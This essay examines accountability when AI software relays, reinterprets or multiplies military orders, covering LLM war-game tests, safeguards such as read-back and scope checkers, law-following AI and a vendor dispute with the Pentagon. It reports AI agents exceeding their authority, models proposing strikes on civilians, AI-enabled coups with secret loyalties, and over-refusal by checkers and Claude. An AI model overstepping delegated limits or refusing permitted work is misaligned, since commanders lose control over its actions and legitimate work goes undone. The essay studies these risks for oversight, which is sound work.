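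Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and won't change their minds. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a machine may cause harm precisely by following its instructions after the situation has changed. The analogy also fails because commanders, unlike patients, mostly accept risks on behalf of other people. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal liability and moral injury, but these are hardly comparable to the risk of being bombed.

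Filler takes a stricter view of the problem of foresight, arguing that commanders may not lawfully or ethically use a system in a setting where they cannot reliably understand how it will behave. They would have to shrink the area, the time and the list of targets until they could foresee the results, or leave the system switched off. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader who once authorised fire that wounded two of his own men, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. This is a sensible rough guide, but the sky over Kuwait in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft, so commanders need to know what is in the engagement area at the time, whether it is in the air or on the ground.

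### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's phrase and base it on mission command, the military term for decentralised execution under a commander's intent. They think meaningful human control is poorly suited to autonomous machines, because constant oversight gives up the speed that makes them useful and requires radio links that an enemy can attack. Under their standard, a human commander sets the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine chooses its actions within them.

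Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through. They present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show.

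The story ends well, which makes the delegation look safer than it is. If the soldier had died on the detour, it would be hard to say who had decided to take it. The commander asked for a recommendation, and someone else had designed or certified a vehicle that would proceed when no reply came. Approving the detour afterwards is not the same as deciding to take it, especially since commanders are more likely to approve actions that turned out well. The same behaviour would be alarming in an armed vehicle, because it would exceed its limits when nobody could stop it.

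Hepworth and colleagues also want to secure accountability across the whole unit, through shared training, norms and controls, and they argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. The Patriot shoot-downs also had such a chain, but tracing it produced a list of contributory factors. A team can share the work of setting limits, but each member can then point to the others' contributions. Filler's sleeping captain shows how military practice can avoid this, since one person still loses her command for the crew's failure. A unit could apply the same principle by naming, for each limit, one officer who would have to explain why it was set at that level.

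### When the link fails

Supervision depends on communications, which armed forces expect enemies to jam. Miller proposes that the commander decide beforehand what a weapon does if it loses contact. The weapon may continue if the mission would be lawful without a supervisor; otherwise, it must stop attacking.

Both instructions carry risks. An enemy who learns that a weapon stops when it loses contact can disable it with a jammer, while a weapon that continues may attack the clinic with nobody able to intervene. A commander under pressure will be tempted to choose "continue", but at least an identifiable person will have made the choice with time to think. If a weapon cannot store such an instruction, Miller says commanders should plan as if it were fully autonomous wherever jamming is likely. They would then have to limit the area, duration and number of engagements tightly enough to accept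 the weapon operating without a supervisor.

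## When software passes on, rewrites or multiplies an order

Software on the network can change an order so that the weapon receives a different one from the one the commander gave. This problem is less obvious than jamming, which can stop an order from arriving at all.

Software can play three roles between a commander and a weapon. A conduit delivers an order unchanged, an interpreter turns the commander's intent into specific tasks, and a multiplier produces many tasks from one instruction. One program can play all three roles within a minute, so the labels describe how it handled a particular order rather than the program itself. An investigator can usually tell which role the software played by comparing what the commander sent with what the weapon received.

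The comparison also helps identify the order's author. Here, a person is the author of an order if they had authority to give it, knew what it required and chose to send it. Under this test, which is practical rather than legal, some orders that reach a battery have no author.

### Conduits

Suppose the brigade commander names one radar, gives its map reference and orders the battery to destroy it. If the network only carries the message, the commander is the author of the order, and the network matters no more to accountability than a radio would.

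An enemy could forge such an order, or a fault could corrupt a real one. If two digits swap and 43512 becomes 43152, the aim point moves 360 metres, which may be far enough to hit the clinic. An enemy could also record a real order and resend it a week later, after the radar has left.

A digital signature protects against forgery and corruption. The commander's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the text of the order, and the battery checks the code with a matching public key. If even one digit has changed, the check fails. A signed order that is sent again would still pass, so each order also needs a serial number and a time. A signature cannot show that the commander understood the order or that the order was lawful.

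A forged order has no author in this sense, because the forger had no authority to give it, although the forger is to blame for what follows. A corrupted order has no author either, because nobody chose to send it. Any blame on the commander's side falls on whoever ran the network without these checks or the crew that skipped them.

Russia is reportedly introducing a command system called Svod, which combines data from sensors, drones, reconnaissance units and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article on AI in command from the Canadian peace-research organisation Project Ploughshares, describes Svod as partly a response to Russian officers' inability to make timely decisions under highly centralised command. The system is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, and to let lower-level units respond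 faster. The analyst Kateryna Bondar, whom the article cites, considers it less centralised than some comparable Western projects.

Project Ploughshares warns that networks of this kind are open to spoofing and data manipulation, and that spreading decisions across many units blurs responsibility. These dangers can combine. For example, if an enemy plants a false radar site on a shared map, several units may attack it on their own authority. Their orders would all be genuine and correctly signed, but each officer could still blame the map for the mistake.

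Some software also changes the orders it passes on. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which AI agents at different levels of command exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. A summary can turn "strike the radar unless ambulances are present" into "strike the radar". If each summary kept the condition 95 per cent of the time, the condition would survive four summaries only about 81 per cent of the time. Richard, Frase and colleagues add that an error gains authority from each agent that relays it. In another of their scenarios, a naval officer coming on watch inherits a picture of the sea that mixes real observations with the software's inferences, and cannot tell them apart.

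### Interpreters

Most military orders need interpretation. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines a commander's intent as an expression of "the operation's purpose, method and end state".

The American strategist John Boyd compared the understanding between commander and subordinate to a contract. The subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent, and the superior agrees to leave the subordinate wide freedom in how to do it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts that Boyd also thought much of the strength of the German army's version lay in what officers left unsaid. Officers who have trained together don't need to spell out exceptions such as "but not the clinic". Software can't be a party to such a contract, and it has only the text of the order, its training and its settings to go on.

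In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) explains that an agent built on a language model breaks an instruction into sub-goals, chooses which sensors or databases to use, checks the results and repeats the process until it has met the goal. If told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", it might set sub-goals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Software could expand the brigade's order to neutralise air-defence units in the same way. It might add the radars' power supply as a sub-goal and find that the clinic's generator powers one of the radars. If it then nominated the clinic, it would have changed the meaning of the order, even though it had identified the building correctly.

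The Pentagon wants such agents. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Davidovic cites, it promises agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Davidovic also cites its $100 million prize for software that lets people direct unmanned vehicles in plain language. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already rely on language-model agents to combine battlefield data.

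Davidovic's argument rests on the modest requirement that, whatever human control means, human judgement should be part of an ordinary explanation of why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent selects the data and recasts the commander's intent, then neither the commander's intent nor the developer's explains the result. One objection is that a human still makes the final decision. She replies with the case of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that the suspect owned the right type of gun but leaves out the suspect's alibi, which video supports. The prosecutor files the charges, but the officer's omission explains why the suspect was wrongly charged.

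This argument is persuasive about explanation. It also shows that the agent, unlike the police officer, can't be disciplined, which matters for accountability. But Davidovic's conclusion that nobody can justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal settings seems too strong. Human staffs filter and recast information too, and a commander who checks ten proposed tasks against their source data is doing more than signing papers. She answers that people cannot follow an agent's work in real time without another AI to help them. That is convincing when there are thousands of nominations a day, but much less so when there are only ten.

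A harder problem is that software's misreading of an order can look like initiative. Richard and colleagues point out that software may change its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and that the output is the same in both cases. In their view, authority to set priorities then passes to the software without anyone having decided to hand it over. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had authorized.

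Software that interprets orders also has to handle conflicts between them. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) tested four small language models on ten mission commands. One was "send all assets to the east gate immediately", although a standing rule required at least one asset at every gate. The software could follow the rule only by changing the command. Software should ask which of the two the commander meant, as a sergeant would, because otherwise whoever wrote its rules has already decided. Results varied widely. Gemma-2B succeeded on every command, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed all those that involved several events at once. Ten commands are too few to rank the models, but the gap suggests that the choice of model can change how software interprets an order.

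An interpreted task has a human author only if somebody with authority read and adopted it. In the brigade, that person is the approving officer. If the officer approves the list without reading it, the commander is still the author of the general instruction and the officer has formally ordered the strike, but nobody is the author of the decision to hit the clinic.

### Multipliers

Amplification occurs when software turns one order into more, wider or faster action than a human staff would have. It can occur even if the software interprets every word correctly. Suppose all forty nominated targets are real radars and launchers, but a human staff would have found only six of them by evening. A commander who expected six strikes and gets forty has started a larger battle than planned, with more debris, more risk to people nearby and perhaps a stronger enemy response.

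In their March interview, Bateman and Manson discuss 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran and about 6,000 within ten days. Klare reports a White House figure of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | about 600 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

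About 1,500 of the 13,000 were air-defence targets, enough to fill nearly forty lists as long as the brigade's. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes in Iran.

These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. The daily rate fell after the first day, and planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets beforehand. The figures also count strikes, not targets nominated, so they don't show how many targets officers rejected. Manson says the language models in Maven were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding the targets. Still, at this volume an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about 13 wrong strikes.

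Advocates of military AI reply that better data makes each strike more accurate. That may be true, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of the system in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Hudson objects that speed can magnify the consequences of a bad premise before anyone catches it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), objects on military grounds, arguing that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

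Strikes can also lead to more strikes, since Maven can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes. If every ten strikes led to five new nominations and the officer approved them all, the original forty strikes would grow to eighty. With nine new nominations for every ten strikes, the total would reach four hundred. The officer would have approved every strike without anyone having approved the total. Whoever set the pace and left the process running is responsible for that total, and this is usually the commander.

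### What tests of language models have found

Researchers have begun to test language models in the role of a commander or planner and count how many of the models' proposals would be unlawful if a human approved them.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In every run, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike, five of them on plainly civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

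| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Civilian strikes per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | about 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | about 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | about 5.4 |

A run could contain up to 252 actions, so picking at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. All three models made far fewer. Even for the worst model, civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 per cent of the possible actions, but with so many actions in a run, that low rate still meant that two-thirds of its runs contained at least one.

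The last column, the third divided by the second, suggests that the errors were not independent. Most runs had no civilian strikes, but those that had any averaged about five. Drinkall also found that the violence grew. He used historical cases to estimate the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Retaliation among the six simulated countries may explain much of this.

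Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the scenario left out random events and uncertain information. The models were also general-purpose products that nobody had adapted for military use, and all three are now old.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. Each model was asked for a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the countries disguised. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, and a panel of three language models used them to score the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 per cent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. Three small models, of a kind that can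 run on a laptop in the field, scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent.

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The stronger models tended to misjudge proportionality in difficult cases, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing the small models to run faster made them worse, and one model's score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. A model's readiness to refuse military questions was a poor predictor of how lawfully it answered them.

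A weakness of the study is that all three judges were also among the nine models tested, and they finished first, second and fourth. The checklists limit favouritism, but the exact ranking deserves little weight. The gap between large and small models is too wide for favouritism to explain. Newer models may well do better. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 21 models on 519 questions drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules, also reports systematic failures.

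These results also have a legal use. A commander who fields a small compressed model without testing it can hardly claim afterwards that nobody could have foreseen an unlawful suggestion.

### Four versions of the clinic strike

The commander's expectations matter as much as the software's actions. In each version below, the commander gives the same one-sentence order. A staff officer enters it into the software and chooses the settings. The approving officer operates the system and consents to all forty nominations, and the battery hits the clinic.

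In the worst case, the commander intends the harm, having seen a trial list and knowing that the software labels the clinic as a radar site, and uses a lawful-sounding order as cover. The commander is responsible for the strike even though the order never mentions a clinic, and could be convicted of ordering the crime. Under the Rome Statute, a person can also commit a crime through someone else, even someone innocent, such as an officer who approved the strike believing the label.

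Now suppose the commander did not want the harm but foresaw it as likely. Earlier lists contained civilian buildings, the staff officer reported this, and the commander sent the order anyway. Most of the blame belongs to the commander, who knew the risk and had the power to slow the process down. The law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough to make this a war crime. The staff officer acted properly by passing on the warning, but would have shared the blame if they had softened it.

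Responsibility spreads most widely when the commander should have foreseen the harm. For example, the developer's manual may have warned that the model confuses rooftop equipment with antennas, but nobody in the brigade read it. The commander failed to ask, the staff officer failed to read the manual, and the approving officer failed to open the image. Each can blame the others. Probably none of them will be liable for a war crime, so accountability depends on whether the armed forces are willing to discipline several people for one strike.

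Finally, the commander may have had no way to foresee the harm. If the developer changed the model overnight, the developer is to blame for releasing an untested change without notice. If the enemy planted a false radar signal in the clinic, perhaps nobody on the commander's side is at fault. However, Miller argues in the case of autonomous weapons that a commander can use the excuse of unforeseeable harm only once.

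| The commander | Commander | Staff officer | Approving officer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meant the harm | Author of the crime | Guilty only if they knew | Guilty only if they knew | Normally not responsible |
| foresaw it as likely | Mainly to blame; criminal guilt disputed | To blame if they hid the warning | To blame for skipping a possible check | To blame if they hid the error rate |
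| should have foreseen it | To blame for not asking | To blame for not reading the warning | To blame for skipping a possible check | Less to blame, having warned |
| could not have foreseen it | Not to blame the first time | Not to blame unless told of the change | Not to blame if no check would have helped | To blame for an untested or unannounced change |

The wording of the commander's order affects which row applies. Software has much more to add to "neutralise the air-defence units" than to an order that names one radar. A commander who chooses the vague version has chosen to let the software decide the details, and should expect some of those decisions to be poor.

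Official policy is less detailed. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The official listed the operator first and did not mention the developer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function, and documentation whenever accountability passes between officers. Investigators therefore have a named officer to start with, though that officer may have been unable to foresee the error.

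### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the strictest case, because its designers try to make everything between the president and the launch crew pass the order on unchanged. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. The president proves their identity with codes and normally chooses from plans the military has already prepared, so no one has to interpret a phrase such as "neutralise the air defences". A headquarters then sends a short coded message. Launch crews compare its authentication code with one they keep locked away, and act only if the codes match. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must check the message and both must act.

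These measures protect against forgers, faults and rogue officers, but they do not test whether an order is lawful or wise. The two-person rule applies to those who carry out the order, not to the president who gives it.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a political statement with no means of verification. The following month Biden signed a defence act containing a statement of US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act also refers to the validation of commands and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision, but it does not bar AI from early warning or planning. NOTUS reports that the Senate's current defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

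A rule about who makes the final decision does not cover what influences it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, includes a scenario in which the model has twenty turns to save its government from destruction and is told that "all options must be considered". That wording could sway a human reader too. A president who read a similarly worded AI briefing would keep sole control of the decision, but the software would have done much of the interpreting.

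### Keeping a human author

Conventional forces can't choose every strike from a prepared menu, because they face too many targets and the targets move. But they can make sure that a human adopts whatever the software has added to an order. Designers have four main ways to do this.

One safeguard is read-back. Radio operators repeat a message so that the sender can correct it, and an AI-enabled system could do the same with its interpretation of an order before sending it on: "Forty strikes in this sector, on 24 radars, 15 launchers and one generator beside a clinic." A commander who confirms this becomes the author of the longer order. The summary has to come from the tasks themselves, or the software will only paraphrase the commander's original words. Having a simple program count the tasks is also safer than having the same language model describe its own work. *A Proposal for an Agentic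 AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, would also require each recommendation to come with a justification that a human can trace to the data. Read-back is good at catching a change of meaning, but it does not catch a false fact. If the software has labelled the clinic as a radar, the commander will hear "25 radars".

A cap on tasks per authorisation limits how many tasks one order can produce before a person reviews it again. With a cap of ten, the brigade needs four authorisations for its forty strikes. If one nomination in ten is wrong, a batch of ten still has about a 65 per cent chance of containing an error, so the cap helps only if the officer learns the results of one batch before approving the next. In Drinkall's simulations, stopping each run at its first civilian strike would have prevented up to 80 per cent of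 the civilian strikes. The cap must also count tasks that other agents create, or a program could stay within the limit by issuing ten orders that each produce ten more. Even then, a tired officer can defeat the cap by approving all four batches without reviewing them.

Expiry times on orders protect against delay and repetition. Suppose one target in a thousand changes use each day, as when a clinic moves into an empty barracks. The chance that at least one of forty targets has changed is about 4 per cent after a day and 24 per cent after a week. A short expiry time forces somebody to check again, although it can't correct an image that was already out of date when the officer approved the strike. Richard and colleagues would also put expiry conditions on the test evidence for a system that changes in service. A commander would need both a current order and current evidence that the software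 works as its testers described.

The most valuable measure is to require new human authorisation whenever an order's scope grows. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a limit on permissions that tightens at each delegation, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. If the commander authorises strikes on radars and launchers in one sector until midnight, an agent that proposes striking a generator, a building outside the sector, or any target at one in the morning must stop and ask. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that apply such rules just before a model's output becomes an action, and block anything the rules don't allow. A checker needs only a list of permitted places, times, target types and numbers, not an understanding of the commander's intent.

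This would stop the version of the strike in which the software nominates the clinic as a target because of its generator, and it would give any wider order an identifiable author. It would also cause delay, which commanders will be tempted to avoid by writing generous limits at the start, though they would at least have to sign them. A clinic that the software has mislabelled as a radar would still pass, because the checker would treat it as a permitted target in a permitted place. Stopping that strike depends on someone in the chain who has other information about the building and is willing to refuse the order.

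## Refusing an unlawful order when software is in the chain

A soldier who receives an order to commit a crime has a legal duty to refuse it. Armed forces depend on obedience, so the law excuses many soldiers who obey an unlawful order without realizing it is unlawful. Even so, the duty gives everyone between a commander and a weapon some chance to stop a crime. Software reduces that chance, and some lawyers now want software to be designed to refuse unlawful orders.

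### When obedience is no defence

Two trials at Leipzig in 1921 show roughly when a subordinate must refuse an order. Karl Neumann, a German submarine commander, admitted sinking the British hospital ship *Dover Castle*. He had acted on instructions from the German Admiralty, and Germany was then accusing the Allies of using hospital ships to carry troops. The court acquitted him because he had believed the attack was lawful. Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt served on another submarine, whose captain sank the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* and ordered them to fire on the survivors. The court convicted both, although a later ruling overturned the verdict because the captain bore most of the guilt. Germany's claim about hospital ships, if true, might have made Neumann's target lawful, but no such claim could have made it lawful to fire on shipwrecked people.

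After the Second World War the Allies tightened the rule. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed judges to reduce a sentence because of superior orders, but not to acquit. Nuremberg Principle IV, a later restatement, holds subordinates responsible if "a moral choice was in fact possible" for them. Article 33 of the Rome Statute then brought back a limited defence. A subordinate who commits a war crime under orders escapes liability only if all three of these conditions hold:

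1. the subordinate had a legal obligation to obey;
2. the subordinate did not know that the order was unlawful; and
3. the order was not manifestly unlawful.

A manifestly unlawful order is one so plainly illegal that a subordinate cannot plead obedience as a defence. Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

This defence helps people who know the facts but misjudge the law. The missile crew in the fictional brigade have only coordinates, so they hardly need it. It would matter if they knew the building was a clinic and headquarters had told them the enemy was firing from it.

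National rules use similar tests. An American court-martial accepts obedience as a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Court of Military Appeals applied this test in *United States v. Keenan*, where a serviceman had shot an elderly Vietnamese civilian on a corporal's order.

Israel's test for when soldiers must refuse an order comes from the trial of border police who shot dead dozens of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The villagers were coming home from work, unaware of a new curfew. Judge Benjamin Halevy held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order and may not disobey one merely because they feel it is illegal. But they must refuse an order if a "black flag" flies above it, meaning that its illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart".

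Germany's Soldiers' Act forbids soldiers from obeying an order if doing so would be a crime. Those who obey anyway are guilty only if they recognise that the act is a crime or if that is obvious from the circumstances known to them.

These rules leave a wide gap between unlawful orders and manifestly unlawful ones. In that gap, a soldier who obeys usually has a defence, while one who refuses takes a risk, since disobeying a lawful order is an offence. The duty to refuse therefore works best against flagrant crimes, and much less well against a strike that kills too many civilians for the military advantage gained, which few people far from the target could recognise.

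### Each subordinate as a check

A brigade commander who wanted to destroy everything in a sector, including clinics, would once have needed intelligence officers, planners, a legal adviser and several crews, each of whom would have had to choose between taking part and refusing. During the My Lai massacre, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson confronted Lieutenant William Calley, who said he was just following orders. Thompson then landed his helicopter between American soldiers and fleeing villagers. He could intervene because he could see from the air what was happening.

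Fear of punishment is a common excuse for obeying an unlawful order, and sometimes a good one. But West German investigators who studied Nazi crimes found that people who refused such orders had not been punished for it.

The chance that someone objects to an unlawful order depends heavily on how many people see it. Suppose that eight people see the order, and each has a 20 per cent chance of both recognising that it is unlawful and objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. With only two people, it is 36 per cent. If those two see only part of the order, and each one's chance falls to 5 per cent, it is under 10 per cent. People in a real headquarters influence one another, so the figure for eight is probably too high, but an objection is still clearly less likely when fewer people see the order.

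### How software weakens the check

Software reduces the number of people who handle an order and changes what the remaining people see. Suppose a commander types "destroy everything in the sector" into a planning system, which produces 400 tasks, each with coordinates, a weapon and a time. Any staff officer who heard that sentence should recognise it as criminal, but the crew that receives task 212 sees an ordinary fire mission. The order is still unlawful, but the people who could refuse it no longer see the wording that makes it manifestly unlawful.

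The software may also give the crew a reason to obey. A screen that reads "radar site, 0.94" works like Germany's claim about troopships in Neumann's case. Both come from a source that seems better informed, and both would make the attack lawful if true. Neumann could at least have asked the Admiralty for its evidence. A crew member who doubts a label may not know whom to ask, and a task presented as the system's output does not look like a person's decision that someone else could question.

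Article 33 covers orders from a government or a superior, and a program is neither. If a task reached the crew without any human approving it, the crew arguably could not plead superior orders, though they could still say they were mistaken about the target.

### What a subordinate would need to see

Nobody can recognise a manifestly unlawful order from coordinates. Under the German test, which looks to the circumstances known to the soldier, the people who design the crew's screen largely decide what can be obvious to the crew. To restore the check, each task would need to show:

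- what the target is in plain words, with a recent image and its date;
- which facts came from people or sensors and which the software inferred;
- the result of a search of protected-site registers, including when the search found no record;
- the commander's original words, and how many other tasks came from them; and
- the name of the officer who approved the task, with a way to reach that officer.

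Seeing the commander's words helps a crew most when the crime is deliberate. A crew that reads "destroy everything in the sector, task 212 of 400" has clear reason to stop. For an honest mistake, such as the mislabelled clinic, the image and its date are more useful.

Armed forces have reasons to withhold this information. Crews may be captured, so headquarters share intelligence only with people who need it. At thirty seconds a task, a crew with forty tasks would also spend twenty minutes reading. And some soldiers may prefer not to have the image, because knowledge creates liability. A reasonable compromise would be to show all the information to one officer in each firing unit who played no part in approving the target and has authority to hold fire. Fewer people would see the whole order than in a traditional staff, but at least one would.

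### Software that refuses

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building some of the lost resistance into the software. They argue that an AI agent should be loyal to its user only within the law. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user and is worth the risk. Such an agent would still avoid crimes that are easy to detect and trace, because those would get its user into trouble.

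Earlier schemes for law-abiding machines usually translated a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read laws in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would impose duties on an AI agent without giving it any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect the agent to obey every law perfectly, but they would give priority to core criminal and constitutional law. They leave open how much legal risk the agent may take.

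*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government, partly because immunity rules often shield officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of liability deters them less. Under its proposal, anyone who wanted to use an agent in a government role would first have to show that it follows the law, even when someone instructs it to break the law.

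Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) addresses a larger version of the same problem. Its online summary points out that even dictators rely on other people, because military force requires personnel. The paper warns that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves, and could then seize power without anyone else's support. It also warns that the builders of military robots could give them secret loyalties. It recommends, among other measures, auditing systems for such loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and machines that can do the work of soldiers. Current command software does not replace the crews, but it has already reduced the number of staff between them and the commander.

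Law-following software would have helped with the order to "destroy everything in the sector", because the wording alone shows that the order is unlawful. It could have saved the mislabelled clinic only if it used different data from the program that nominated the target.

Software that refuses unlawful orders would be easier to remove than a human adviser who does the same, because an administrator can replace one model with another, while a commander can't quickly retrain a legal adviser. If every unit runs the same model, they all share its blind spots, so eight copies given the same data are closer to one independent check than to eight.

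*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of law-following AI, notes that the proposal draws on the law of agency, which developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable when they break it. Software can be given such a duty but cannot be held accountable for breaching it, so if it lets an unlawful order through, investigators still need a human who was responsible for stopping the order.

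### Three objections to a machine veto

Legal judgement in war depends heavily on context that the software may lack, such as the military advantage expected from a strike. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, a concept that does not transfer simply to AI systems. It also notes that laws written for human conduct may not cover actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at a machine's speed and scale. For example, forty strikes might each pass a legal check even if nobody would have approved all forty together.

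Wrong refusals can also kill people. If a program mistakes an enemy missile launcher for an ambulance and blocks fire on it, the launcher's missile may then kill someone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a harmless example. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used a commercial version of the language model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but a battery under attack would not have time for that.

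Most of the orders stopped by even a fairly accurate checker would be lawful, because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose 5 of the 5,000 orders in a day are manifestly unlawful, and the checker stops 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. It would stop four or five unlawful orders and about a hundred lawful ones. Roughly 96 per cent of its refusals would be wrong, and commanders would soon demand a way to turn it off. Tests by Li and colleagues also showed that a cautious model isn't necessarily a discerning one.

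The objection about democracy is the most serious. Voters elect the people who direct the armed forces, but not a model or the engineers who trained it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that following democratically enacted laws is a more legitimate aim for AI than following values its developers chose. That is a good answer when the law is clear, but unclear law has to be interpreted, and a machine that made the final decision would take that job from government lawyers and courts.

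### Asking someone else before refusing

Most of these objections apply to an outright refusal and have much less force against a system that asks somebody else. Designers can choose between four responses to a doubtful order, which leave the decision with different people:

| Response | What happens to the task | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | It continues with a warning attached | Whoever reads the warning |
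| Pause | It waits for the sender to confirm | The person who gave the order |
| Escalate | It waits for a lawyer or a second commander | Someone who did not give the order |
| Refuse | It stops, and the sender cannot override | In effect, whoever wrote the rule |

Escalation has a clear advantage for accountability because a second commander who lets the order proceed can be identified as someone who knew about the problem and accepted it. A pause similarly prevents the original commander from claiming ignorance, but it does not stop a commander who intends the crime. A refusal may prevent the harm without anyone having judged the order.

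Escalation also makes false alarms tolerable. In the example above, the checker would refer about 104 tasks a day. At five minutes each, a lawyer could review them in one long shift of a little under nine hours, whereas the same error rates would make a veto unworkable. But the lawyer or second commander must be free to disagree with the first commander, which is unlikely if the first commander writes their performance reports.

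Escalation fails in two situations. In missile defence there may be only seconds to act, so waiting for a lawyer amounts to refusing. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand what the system does if nobody replies. In the second situation, the unlawful order comes from the top, as in a coup, and the person who gave it may control everyone to whom the system could escalate.

Halevy's test suggests that systems could refuse outright only a short list of black-flag orders, such as firing on prisoners or arresting a legislature, and escalate any other order that looks doubtful. A commander could get around a refusal by entering the prisoners as enemy fighters, but that lie would be evidence of intent.

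### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A company that supplies the software can also try to limit how armed forces use it. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, fought over such limits in public and then in court.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language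 into all its AI contracts.

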